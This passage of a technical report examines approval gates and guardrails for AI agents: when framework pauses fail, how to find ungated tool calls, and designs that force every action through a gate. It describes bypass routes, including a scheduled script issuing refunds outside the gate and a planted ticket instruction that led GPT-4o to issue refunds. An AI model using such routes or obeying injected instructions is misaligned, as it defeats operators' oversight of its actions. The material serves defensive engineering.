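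Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate, to find out which actions run while the gate waits for a decision. LangGraph groups steps into batches and runs each batch's steps at the same time. All 577 actions in the same batch as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions in later batches. A faster decision from the manager would make no difference, because the other actions in the gate's batch finish before the application can pass the decision on.

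The repeated actions occur because LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning when a run resumes after an approval. If the step charged a card and then asked for approval, it charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. A gate that reads the model's output would miss the second charge, because the model has made no new call.

### How often live models trigger the problem

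The tests without a model show what the frameworks permit. To find out whether models cause the problem, Khan gave several of them ten short tasks, each with one consequential tool, such as a transfer, and two harmless lookups. Khan counted how often a model requested the consequential action in the same turn as a lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek's V4 Flash in none.

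Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and ran each of the three tasks most likely to cause trouble 100 times per model. The consequential action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). Of these, 133 were with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. GPT-4o gave similar results with LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

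The 18% is not the rate at which frameworks carry out actions that a person is about to reject. Khan's test workflow had the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, whereas the shop's setup puts the approval on the refund itself. If the model requested a refund and a lookup together, the framework would hold the refund and run the lookup, which does no harm. In the random workflows, too, every action placed behind the gate waited for the decision.

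The action ran every time the model requested the two calls together. The workflow's layout made this almost inevitable, and Khan accepts that the mechanism predicts it. How often the models combined the calls did vary, and Khan had chosen the tasks that made them do it most.

Models rarely combined a consequential action with a lookup in the same turn on more ordinary work. Khan also examined two models on τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Of 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those also included a lookup. The models tended to gather information first and then act one step at a time.

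A turn with two consequential actions is more worrying, because the call that bypasses the guardrail can then do real harm. Claude never produced such a turn on τ-bench, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action. Khan also wrote five tasks that naturally involve two such actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team. GPT-4o requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Tasks like these may be common. On τ-bench, the reference solutions to 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks include at least two consequential actions.

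Hostile text can also cause a model to combine the calls. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o combined the refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The workflow had the same layout as before, so the differences between models are more informative than the fact that the refund ran.

There is little evidence from real deployments. Khan collected 13 public reports of failures in these pause, resume and cancel features, mostly from LangGraph's issue trackers. Five concerned parallel approvals, but no user in those five reported that an action had gone ahead while someone was deciding. Such actions may be rare, or users may not notice them. The findings may also not hold for current models, which may combine calls more or less often than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024.

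The shop could require approval for every action it would want to stop, including the e-mail, so that each call waits behind its own gate. This may be less reliable in LangGraph, where a maintainer has reported that a step with two pending approvals runs again after only one is resolved. A framework could also hold back every consequential action in a batch until all approvals are settled, though this would be slower. Khan prefers a separate gate outside the framework that every action must pass.

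### Publishing where enforcement is impossible

OpenAI and Microsoft document their exclusions, but a developer has to piece them together from several guides. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) suggest a more systematic remedy. Their open-source library, AgentAssert, applies one set of rules through adapters for different frameworks. Its published capability matrix lists what the library can and cannot enforce at each place where an adapter can attach. The researchers consider the entries showing what it cannot enforce the most important. If the documentation implied uniform coverage, people would rely on the library in frameworks where it cannot block anything.

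The matrix distinguishes pre-action denial, which stops a call before it runs, from post-action denial, which lets the call run and then withholds the result from the agent. Only pre-action denial can prevent an action such as a refund, yet a framework may describe both as "enforcement". OpenAI's output guardrails for tools and CrewAI's request for human feedback are both post-action, though they can still keep sensitive data from the model.

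Bhardwaj and colleagues write that an action can be intercepted in only three places: inside the framework, between the agent and its tool servers, and between the agent and the model provider. A hook inside the framework can identify which agent made a call, but each framework needs its own adapter. A proxy in front of the model provider has to reconstruct the calls from web traffic, and when several agents share a process, it needs further information to identify which one made a call. The list omits the operating system, where the control with the widest coverage in guardscope ran.

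They also recommend a third verdict, "unevaluated", for when the check itself breaks down. Their library excludes these actions when it calculates how often an agent follows the rules. That is sensible for measuring compliance, but a coverage figure has to include every executed call without a verdict.

No one has tested whether capability matrices make agents safer. The paper's experiments mostly concern how often agents fail together and how to calculate reliability from that, and none checks the matrix against real frameworks. Still, publishing a matrix takes little effort, and a false entry is easier to disprove than a general claim of protection.

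A useful matrix has to list kinds of tools as well as points in the run. agentgateway (2026), a guide to the network gateway of that name, compares the product with eight points at which Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can apply rules. The gateway covers four of them: before and after each model call, and before and after each tool call. Its tool guardrails apply only to MCP traffic, so calls to the shop's own four functions would never reach them. A reader who saw only the list of points could conclude that the gateway checks all tool calls.

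Given Khan's results, the matrix should also record whether waiting for an approval pauses parallel actions or only the call that needs it. Each entry also needs a version number, since OpenAI's JavaScript guardrails began covering local MCP tools within five months. Even with an up-to-date matrix, the shop could not tell whether a particular MCP tool in Foundry goes through the gateway, because that depends on when a colleague created the tool.

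## How to find calls and tools the gate has missed

The shop's developers can look for gaps in their gate by reading the source code before the agent runs, comparing its tools with the gate's list as it starts, matching logs after it has run, and sending test calls at any time. Each method finds some gaps that the others miss, but they all work only if somebody knows the agent exists.

### Checking the source code

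Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so it can find an ungated path that nobody has ever used. Linux developers needed this in the early 2000s for the Linux Security Modules project, which lets administrators choose their own access rules for the kernel. They had inserted the project's checks, called hooks, into the kernel's source code by hand, and wherever they forgot one, an operation could run unchecked.

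Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, set out to verify that a hook comes before every operation on twelve kinds of kernel object, such as files and sockets. Their tool, CQUAL, lets programmers add labels to the data types in a program. They used three rules:

1. Every object of the twelve kinds starts with the label "unchecked".
2. A function that reads or writes the object's contents accepts it only with the label "checked".
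3. A hook changes the label from "unchecked" to "checked".

CQUAL then follows the objects as functions pass them to one another. If an unchecked object can reach a function that requires a checked one, some path has no hook, and CQUAL reports a type error. The kernel had too many objects to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find them and wrote scripts to add the labels.

The analysis found several potential vulnerabilities. The researchers showed that an attacker could exploit one, and later kernel releases included a fix. The researchers left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the objects, and handled a few unusual functions by hand. The labels also can't show whether a hook makes the right check, since a program with permission to read a file might then write to it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate and harder problem, because someone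 must first work out which permissions each operation needs.

Khan offers a much simpler check for agents. Developers register the functions that have outside effects, and a linter, a program that scans source code for mistakes, flags any call to them that bypasses the gate's wrapper. If someone at the shop writes a clean-up script that calls the refund function directly, the linter reports the line. Without the linter, the call may go unnoticed because it runs normally and produces no error.

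The linter can't check the code inside third-party libraries. It also misses dynamic dispatch, where the program picks a function while it is running, for example by looking up a name in a table. This gap is serious for agents because many dispatchers choose functions this way. Khan claims only that the linter makes accidental bypass less likely.

### Mapping an agent's tools and guards

Agent frameworks add another difficulty. Developers often give an agent a tool by putting it in a list, so the code contains no call from the agent to the tool for an ordinary analysis to follow. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The paper's program, AgentFlow, uses these rules to build a graph of a project's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies, such as approvals.

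AgentFlow represents each possible step from an agent to a tool as a triple of agent, policy and tool. It leaves the policy blank if it finds none, so a developer could use the graph to list every tool that an agent can reach without a guard. The graph also covers handoffs between agents. In the researchers' example, a research agent can pass the conversation to a second agent, which needs approval to send an e-mail, and the graph includes both the handoff and the approval.

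Wang and colleagues used AgentFlow to look for agents in which text from a prompt could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. It flagged 238 of 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, or 4.4%. They did not test it as a search for missing guards. The published definition of the search counts a tool as reachable even if a policy guards it, so a flagged project does not necessarily have a gap in its gate.

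Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. Of 100 reports, 73 were correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed, often because it could only read data. They also examined 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no report, and found nine that AgentFlow should have flagged. Since AgentFlow left most projects unflagged, a 9% miss rate could mean it missed more risks than it found. The causes of these misses included custom wrappers and tools that the program attaches while it runs, and the linter misses similar cases.

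In a smaller test on 60 projects, AgentFlow found 314 tools and similar capabilities but only 60 control policies. Two older programs found no policies. One policy can cover several tools, so these counts don't show that most of the tools were unguarded. AgentFlow is weaker on structures that developers design themselves, so it might well fail to detect the shop's home-made gate.

### Comparing tool lists at start-up

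The source code doesn't show which tools the colleague's MCP server will offer, because the agent requests that list while it is running. The developers can add a start-up check that collects the tools in the dispatcher's registry, the tools on each MCP server and any enabled hosted tools, then compares them with the gate's list. If the lists differ, the agent does not start.

A tool that is missing from the gate's list may run without a check. A rule for a tool that no longer exists also matters, because someone may have renamed the tool and left the rule applying to nothing.

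At the shop, the gate lists four functions, but the agent also has the shell, web search and three MCP tools. The check would find these five extra tools, and the developers would have to put each one behind the gate, remove it or record it as an exception. They should compare server names as well as tool names, because two servers can use the same name for different tools.

If the gate's list matches the registry, the gate has an entry for each tool, but calls to a tool may still bypass the gate. If the developers generate the list from the registry, the two will always match and the check is worthless, so the list has to come from people who have reviewed the tools.

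Because MCP servers can change their tools, the application needs to repeat the comparison whenever it receives a new list. It needs to compare hashes of the tool definitions, because comparing names alone won't reveal that a tool has changed but kept its name.

Refusing to start is a harsh response. If a supplier adds a harmless tool overnight, the shop has no support agent in the morning, and someone may switch off the check. The developers could instead start the agent without the new tool, provided the dispatcher can't run it.

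Keeping the list that was in force during each run also helps. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for logs and traces. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* include a field for the tool definitions available to the agent or model. The field is opt-in, so developers have to turn it on before the runs they may need to check.

### Matching the gate's log with other logs

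Logs show what the agent did. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang used kernel logs to supplement the static analysis of the kernel. They logged each security check and each sensitive operation as it ran, then looked for operations whose checks differed from the usual pattern.

The researchers did not need a complete list of the correct checks because they assumed most hooks were in the right place. If the same operation had a check on one path and none on another, they investigated. They found three bugs in the file system's hooks, which Linux developers have since fixed. The method can only find faults on paths that run during the test. Static analysis can cover the rest of the code but tends to give more false alarms.

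Developers can compare the tool calls in the model's responses with the gate's decision records to find calls that the dispatcher ran without sending them to the gate. They can also compare the decision records with effects logged by tool servers, the payment service, the mail server or the network, which can reveal effects that don't correspond to any call from the model.

In an invented example, the shop's developers have disconnected the colleague's server, switched off web search and put the shell behind the gate. The model writes 240 tool calls in one day. The gate has 240 decision records with the same identifiers, so the first comparison finds nothing unmatched. Of those records, 228 allow the call and 12 refuse it.

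For the second comparison, each function's wrapper sends the ID of the gate's decision to the service that carries out the action. The service stores that ID with the effect.

| Log (invented figures) | Effects | With a decision record | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Document search | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Mail server | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Payment service | 21 | 18 | 3 |

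The other two allowed calls were shell commands. The payment service has three refunds that the gate knows nothing about. A few entries from the day show how they happened:

| Time | Event | Model's log | Gate's log | Payment service's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Refund | `call-088` | `g-088`, allowed | `rf-7702`, with reference `g-088` |
| 11:12 | Refund | `call-091` | `g-091`, refused | no entry |
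| 16:20 | Shell command that schedules a script | `call-131` | `g-131`, allowed | no entry |
| 23:00 | Refund | no entry | no entry | `rf-7719`, no reference |

The script issued `rf-7719` and two more refunds at 23:00, using credentials stored on the machine. The model wrote no tool call at that time, so the first comparison had nothing to match.

Across the four logs, 226 of the 229 effects (98.7%) have a decision record. For refunds alone, 18 of 21 (86%) do. The developers should calculate this percentage separately for each kind of effect, or the many harmless lookups will hide a problem with refunds.

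They should also check that none of the 12 refused calls had an effect, because a faulty dispatcher might run a call despite a refusal. An allowed call with no observed effect is usually less worrying, because it may have failed or its effect may be in a log that nobody collects.

### False alarms and false matches

An unmatched entry is a reason to investigate, and many have innocent explanations.

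Retries are a common cause of false alarms. If the refund function gets no reply, it may send the request again, and the payment service then logs two requests for one decision. The developers can avoid these false alarms by counting only completed refunds. If two refunds were completed under one decision, the alarm is justified.

Frameworks can also give the same action a new identifier when they restart a step. Khan advises checking once for each framework whether identifiers stay the same after a restart. A safer choice is to build the identifier from the action itself, such as the word "refund" and the order number, but then two legitimate partial refunds on one order would look like a duplicate.

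With nested calls, one approved call can have several effects. If the refund function also e-mails a receipt, the mail server will have a message with no gate decision of its own. The function can attach the refund's identifier to the receipt, and the developers can record that each refund should produce one e-mail, so that a second e-mail would still stand out.

If a service has no field for an identifier, developers have to match entries by time, customer and amount, and may pair a decision with the wrong effect. Suppose the agent's approved refund of 20 pounds fails, but a script refunds the same customer 20 pounds a minute later. The developers could match the script's refund to the agent's approval. Refunds that staff issue through the agent's account will also appear as unmatched entries, so the agent should have its own account.

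A script could copy an identifier from an earlier refund, so a matching identifier doesn't prove that the gate approved a new one. Each identifier should match only one action, and that action's customer and amount should be the ones the gate approved.

### Where the second log comes from

Agents write logs in many formats, which makes matching harder. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a common record for requests to a model, including those it answers with a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add a record for running a tool. Together, these records could supply the model's side and the dispatcher's side of a comparison.

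These formats are still marked "Development" and keep changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field for the model provider, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 required the title of each tool-execution record to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry also says that software using version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to a newer version by default. Two agents in one company may therefore use different field names, and a matching script written for only one set could report hundreds of false gaps.

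A log in a common format can still be incomplete. If the dispatcher writes these records, a script that contacts the payment service directly will leave none. *AgentSight* (2025) instead collects evidence from the operating system using eBPF, which runs small verified programs inside the kernel. It intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic to capture what the agent intends to do, and monitors system calls to see what the agent does on the machine.

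With both records, developers can look for actions on the machine that the model never requested. But one shell command can produce many system calls, and someone has to decide which ones belong to that command. The kernel also can't show what a remote service did with a request, or what a hosted tool did on the provider's servers. For those, developers need the service's own log.

### What a clean comparison proves

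If the developers match *n* effects with decision records and find no records missing, they can use this result to estimate how often the agent might still bypass the gate.

Let *p* be the share of effects that bypass the gate. If the observations are independent, the probability of finding no bypass in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

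*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If no bypasses are found, the limit is about 1% with 300 effects and about 0.1% with 3,000. If the true rate were higher than the limit, the chance of finding no bypasses would be less than 5%.

The calculation depends heavily on the matches being independent. If a single job sends the same e-mail to 3,000 customers, the 3,000 matches are close to one observation, because they all went through the same code for the same reason. The developers should also calculate the limit for serious effects separately. If only 60 of the 3,000 effects were refunds, the limit for refunds is 5%.

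The limit covers only routes that the agent used. If the agent never opened the shell during the month, every effect from the shell could bypass the gate and the result would still be 0.1%. The limit also applies to ordinary use, not to an attack, and it holds only if the logs contain every effect.

### Sending a forbidden call down each path

Developers can test routes that the agent rarely uses by sending a negative probe, which is a harmless call that the gate should refuse. For example, the shop could forbid refunds on a test order and then request a one-penny refund on it, so that it would lose only a penny if the gate missed the call.

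The test program should send the probe directly to the dispatcher. If the developers asked the model to make the call, the model might decline, and they would learn nothing about the gate.

An error message doesn't prove that the gate refused the call, because the network might be down or the order number might be wrong. The developers need to confirm that the gate logged a refusal under the probe's identifier and that the payment service made no refund. They should also run the same call in a test system with the gate switched off, to check that it can succeed.

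Khan built a similar safeguard into a test of a Linux feature that restricts where a tool can write files. Before each run, the test program granted no write permission and confirmed that a write failed. Without this check, a kernel that wasn't enforcing the restriction could have appeared to pass.

Developers need a probe for each path, even where two paths lead to the same effect. To test scheduled jobs, they must schedule a forbidden action and check again after the job has run. They can't usefully probe hosted web search, since the shop's gate never receives those calls.

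A successful probe shows that the gate received and refused one call on one day. An update or a new connection can change a call's route, as with MCP tools in Microsoft Foundry, so the developers should repeat the probes after every such change. Probes won't reveal a path that is missing from the developers' list.

### Finding agents and servers that nobody declared

The shop may also have agents the developers don't know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. "Shadow AI" is AI software that employees use without their organisation's approval.

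Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans Windows computers every hour. It reads information that Windows already keeps, including running programs, network connections, recently looked-up domain names, installed software and settings. It compares this information with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services and related sites.

A homemade agent may be a short script with no product name to look up, so Agent Detector looks for a program that is connected to a known model service and has also started a shell or a similar program. Either sign alone would be weak evidence, because chat programs also connect to models and many installers run shell commands.

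The detector finds MCP servers by reading the configuration files in a user's profile, where programs such as Claude Desktop, Codex and Cursor list their servers. It also recognises running servers from the commands that started them. It doesn't read configuration files inside project folders, so if the shop's colleague had declared the MCP server in one of those files, the scan could find it only while it was running.

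When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice they have to acknowledge and logs their response, but it doesn't block the agent.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on the first author's computer with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same script as an agent but contacted an ordinary service, such as a software package index. The researchers ran each test five times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules. The table gives the majority result for a user without administrator rights.

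| Detection rule | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Program has the name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter or similar program has a secure web connection and has started a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program has a secure web connection and has started a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The two rules based on behaviour flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. No such rule can distinguish an agent from its exact twin, because they differ only in which service they contact.

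Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had corrected two of its rules after seeing it fail on the same tests, and it found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their test is too small to rank the detectors.

The test scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, while in normal use an hour can pass between scans. In a separate experiment, an agent connected only now and then, and the detector found it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans (38%). The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, and one inside WSL 2, a Linux environment on Windows.

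The detector can also miss long connections. Many model services share network addresses with unrelated sites, so the detector has to rely on the domain name the computer looked up before connecting. Windows keeps that name for only a few minutes. In the experiment, the detector could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, though all were still open. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open.

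Continuous logging could catch more of these agents. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that flags any program that looks up a model service and then starts a shell, but they didn't test it. Even a correct detection shows only that an agent or server is present, so the shop's developers would still have to list its tools and find out whether any of its calls go through their gate.

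## How to make the gate the only route

The shop's developers could keep finding ungated calls one at a time, or they could build the agent so that a call can't take effect without the gate. Several designs aim to do this, and a good way to compare them is to ask what happens when somebody adds a tool and forgets to connect it to the gate.

Suppose a colleague writes a second refund function, `refund_shipping`, and forgets the wrapper. In a design that fails open, the function runs, the customer gets her money and nobody notices. In other designs, the function can't reach the payment service and raises an error the first time the agent calls it, so somebody investigates and adds the wrapper. Khan makes this comparison for SoundGate, the external gate proposed in "Stop Means Stop". Saltzer and Schroeder preferred default-deny because its mistakes are visible in this way.

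### Wrappers inside the agent's process

In the shop's current design, each function asks the gate for permission and then acts. Khan's Python wrapper is only 22 lines and hardly changes from one framework to the next, and the JavaScript version is 42. Finding every tool in a real codebase that needs a wrapper is harder. A linter can catch some of the omissions, but any function it misses still runs silently.

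Wrappers are also a weak boundary against hostile code. The wrapper, the tool and the credentials share one process. Any other code in that process has the same privileges, so it can call the function underneath the wrapper, replace the wrapper or read the payment key from memory. This breaks Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor.

The system in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) checks each call against a task's permissions before a Python program runs the tool. The agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Agenra enforces that separation inside the Python process, and Shivakumar, Priya and Gao state that this "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". This is adequate for an agent that only fills in tool names and arguments, because its text never runs as code, but not for an agent that can run its own programs in the same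 process.

### Patching the dispatcher and the HTTP libraries

A program can add the checks so that developers don't have to remember to. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built one, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). It changes selected methods in the agent's software so that each contacts a monitor before doing its work.

FORGE patches two kinds of method. One is the method that dispatches tool calls in a framework, and the researchers have done this for LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit and langroid. The other is the method that sends a web request in httpx and requests, two common Python libraries. A call then goes through these steps:

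1. The patched method pauses the action and identifies the message that led to it.
2. It sends the monitor a description of the action, with credentials that show who is acting.
3. The monitor waits until its record of the session includes everything that could have influenced the action.
4. It applies the policy, a set of rules in the logic language Datalog. One rule might refuse an external e-mail if the agent has read both a secret file and an untrusted document.
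5. If any rule denies the action, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason. If a rule allows it and none denies it, the action goes ahead. If no rule applies, the deployment's default decides.

FORGE would check `refund_shipping` without a wrapper, because the patched dispatcher handles every function the framework runs. If the function sends its request through one of the two libraries, the monitor also receives that request. This partly closes a gap in guardscope, which lists connections a tool opens itself among the paths that bypass every control inside the harness.

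Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a group of agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. The policy required a supervisor's approval before an agent read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 answers were correct either way. The average trial grew from 59 to 67 seconds, because agents tried to read the labels, received a refusal, asked for approval and tried again. The check itself is fast, with a median delay on the agent's side of 0.72 milliseconds when 32 agents were at work on a different benchmark.

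The patches cover only calls to the patched methods. Palumbo and colleagues write of the HTTP patches that "actions cannot bypass the monitor by routing around the framework", but their limitations section more accurately excludes actions that use neither the framework's dispatcher nor the patched libraries, such as code that opens a raw network connection. A separate program started from the shell would probably escape too, since the patches are in the agent's own Python process.

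With FORGE, a developer has to remember to cover each framework and library rather than each tool. That leaves fewer things to forget, but an omission still fails open, so calls made through a missed framework or library run unchecked.

The team's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool outputs, include an example of an ungated path. When the agent was only reminded of the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE's policy reduced this to 0.9%, which includes attacks counted as successes only because the agent attempted a forbidden call that FORGE blocked. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, all through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this setup. The policy also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

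### A separate proxy

Running the gate in its own process protects it from the agent's code. *Causality Laundering* takes this approach with ARM, the "Agentic Reference Monitor". ARM is an MCP proxy that offers the agent the same tools as the servers behind it and forwards only the calls it allows.

Chinaei claims complete mediation for ARM because it is the only MCP proxy between the agent and the tool servers, so "there is no alternative path". Chinaei assumes that the deployed agent reaches the outside world only through tool calls that ARM receives. This is doubtful because Chinaei's own list of sensitive tools includes one that runs code. If ARM allows a program to run on a machine with an open network, the program can contact a service without making another tool call.

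For agents that don't use MCP, the developer has to call ARM's check before each tool, so the gate is again a wrapper. Chinaei tested a small prototype on three attack sequences. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler version of its tracking missed them all. But every attack went through the proxy, so the test measured ARM's decisions and could not have revealed a route around the proxy.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, are more explicit about what their proxy assumes. The researchers work at Redpanda, a data company that runs a version of the proxy in production. They call the design out-of-band policy enforcement, meaning the policy operates outside the agent's reasoning and beyond its reach.

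The proxy processes both the request and the response of each call. It can refuse a request, hold it for an outside decision, or narrow it, for example by limiting a search to one project. It can also remove records and fields from a response before the model receives it. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and rules for a particular agent can only tighten those limits.

The threat model requires every relevant call to go through the proxy and puts paths that bypass it out of scope. Millstone and colleagues also warn against the common practice of leaving a tool off the agent's list instead of mediating calls to it. The agent or its code may still be able to call a tool that it can't discover, so the proxy has to check the call itself. Even calls sent to the right address may need further work, because the released version covers complete requests and responses over HTTP. Other kinds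 of MCP traffic, such as requests for documents and prompts, need separate handling.

The team compared agents with and without the proxy in 3,621 benchmark trials on imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action succeeded. In the main comparison, the proxy reduced failures from 57.6% to 0.2% of trials. The agent also did what the user asked less often, in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%. Like Chinaei's results, these results are about calls that reach the gate.

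Neither proxy would stop `refund_shipping`, because this local function contacts the payment service directly. A proxy is harder to tamper with than a wrapper, but on its own it still lets calls through after the same mistake. The shop also has to block the other routes or make them useless.

### Confinement by the operating system

SoundGate combines an external gate with operating-system rules that block other routes. The gate is a small program, separate from the agent framework. A wrapper sends it the run's identity, a key that names the action (such as `refund:` followed by the order number) and a flag for whether the action needs approval. The gate then releases, holds or refuses the action. It refuses any action that comes from a cancelled run, that a person has rejected or that it has already released. These rules address the approval, replay and cancellation failures that Khan measured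 in agent frameworks.

They apply only to actions that wrappers submit, and Khan sets out five ways to make sure that happens.

| Method | Enforced by | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | convention | tools that developers route through it | any tool they forget |
| Linter | code scan | direct calls to registered functions | functions chosen at run time, third-party code |
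| Network namespace | kernel, by routing | all network traffic from the confined process | files, local connections between programs, shared memory |
| Address rules in the kernel | kernel, at each attempt | connections and single messages to any address except the gate's | files, local connections between programs, shared memory |
| System-call restrictions | kernel | file writes, local connections, shared memory | any of these channels that the profile doesn't restrict |

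A network namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own private network. Khan runs the gate inside a namespace that contains only the loopback interface, which programs on one machine use to communicate. If an unwrapped tool tries to contact an outside service, the kernel returns a "network unreachable" error. Khan repeated the repair tests for all five Python frameworks inside such a namespace, and the gate still blocked every failure it was meant to block.

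The address rules do a similar job without a private network. Khan used eBPF to attach four small programs to the kernel, covering connections and standalone messages over both IPv4 and IPv6. The programs block every destination except the gate. Khan recommends this method where the kernel supports it.

A tool can also have an effect without using the network. It can write a file that another program acts on, contact a program on the same machine or pass data through shared memory. Khan wrote a stand-in for an unwrapped tool that tried all three, and all three succeeded without confinement. Khan then applied a seccomp profile, which is a Linux filter on the system calls a process may make, and all three failed. The tool could still submit an action to the gate over a connection that was already open.

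The profile blocks every file write, which is too strict for a tool that needs a working folder. Landlock, another Linux feature, can grant access folder by folder. In Khan's test, a tool could write to its own folder, but the kernel refused writes to a shared file and to a location outside any grant. The rules did not restrict reading, so a confined tool could still open a credentials file if its account had access.

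Network rules and file rules depend on each other. Programs the agent starts inherit its restrictions, so a script it launches from the shell is also confined. But the machine's scheduler runs outside the confinement, and a job it starts has the scheduler's network access. The three refunds at 23:00 in the earlier example could therefore still happen under network rules alone. To schedule the job, the agent's process has to write a file or contact the scheduler locally, and the system-call restrictions are meant to prevent both.

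### What forced routing still needs

With any of the kernel's network controls in place, `refund_shipping` fails the first time anybody runs it. But the shop would also need another component on the gate's side to carry out approved requests. In SoundGate, the gate returns a verdict and the wrapper then performs the action. If the wrapper's process can reach only the gate, it can't contact the payment service, even after the gate releases a call.

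The agent also has to reach its language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. Khan's tests in the namespace didn't need this connection because a script replaced the model and the tests depended on nothing outside. In a working agent, the developers could run the tools in a separate process from the code that contacts the model, and confine only the tools. Otherwise they would have to let the model's traffic through and write separate rules for it.

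Even when every call must go through the gate, a call can carry false information. The wrapper marks whether an action needs SoundGate's approval, so hostile code could submit a refund marked as needing none. Khan puts dishonest submitters out of scope. The shop could close this gap by storing the approval rules in the gate, which would look up each action instead of relying on the wrapper's label.

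Since the confined process must be able to contact the gate, hostile code could try to send the gate a forged approval. SoundGate guards against this by requiring each decision to include an authentication code computed from a secret that only the approver's software should hold. In Khan's tests, the gate refused both forged approvals and forged rejections.

The kernel methods work only on Linux, and Khan did not build equivalents for other systems. The methods also don't cover tools that gain administrator rights or exploit a flaw in the kernel, and neither do most sandboxes.

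### The cost per call

The gate's decision takes about 290 nanoseconds, and almost all the delay comes from communicating with it.

| What Khan measured | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Decision alone, inside the gate's process | 0.0003 ms |
| Full request from a Python program on the same machine | 0.053 ms |
| One write during τ-bench shop tasks | 1.1 ms |
| Request when the gate saves each decision to disk first | 7 to 11 ms |

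A delay of 0.053 milliseconds adds about 0.03% to a card payment that takes 200 milliseconds. Khan ran 20 customer-service episodes on τ-bench with the gate and 20 without. The gate released all 20 writes it received, and the median episode took about 37 seconds with the gate and 38 without. The test approved each write immediately, so it measured the software's delay but not the time a manager would take to approve a write.

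An outage is a bigger problem than the delay, because the wrapper has to refuse calls while the gate is unavailable. The shop's agent can't issue any refunds during that time. If the wrapper let calls through instead, a crash would open the route that the design is meant to close. Khan killed the gate mid-session, and the next action did not run. After a restart, the gate still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash.

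### Credentials that only the gate holds

The shop can also leave the other routes open but make them useless. If only the gate holds the key to the payment service, a direct request still reaches the service, which rejects it because it lacks the key.

Millstone and colleagues build their proxy so that "the backend credential stays behind the boundary." The agent's program sends a request without the credential, and the proxy checks it, makes the real request under its own credential and returns the result. FORGE's monitor can similarly add a credential to a web request after allowing the action. Both papers describe this as a design feature, but their main experiments don't measure it, so the case for it rests mostly on how authentication works.

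This approach works even when someone forgets to wrap a tool. `refund_shipping` has no key to send, so the payment service returns an error and somebody investigates. The 23:00 script fails the same way, because it relied on credentials stored on the machine. The protection doesn't depend on Linux, because the payment service rejects the calls.

To get this protection, the developers should issue a new key, give it only to the gate and cancel the old one. Copies of the old key may remain in configuration files, in backups or on a colleague's laptop. The gate then becomes a more valuable target, because anyone who takes it over gets every key it holds.

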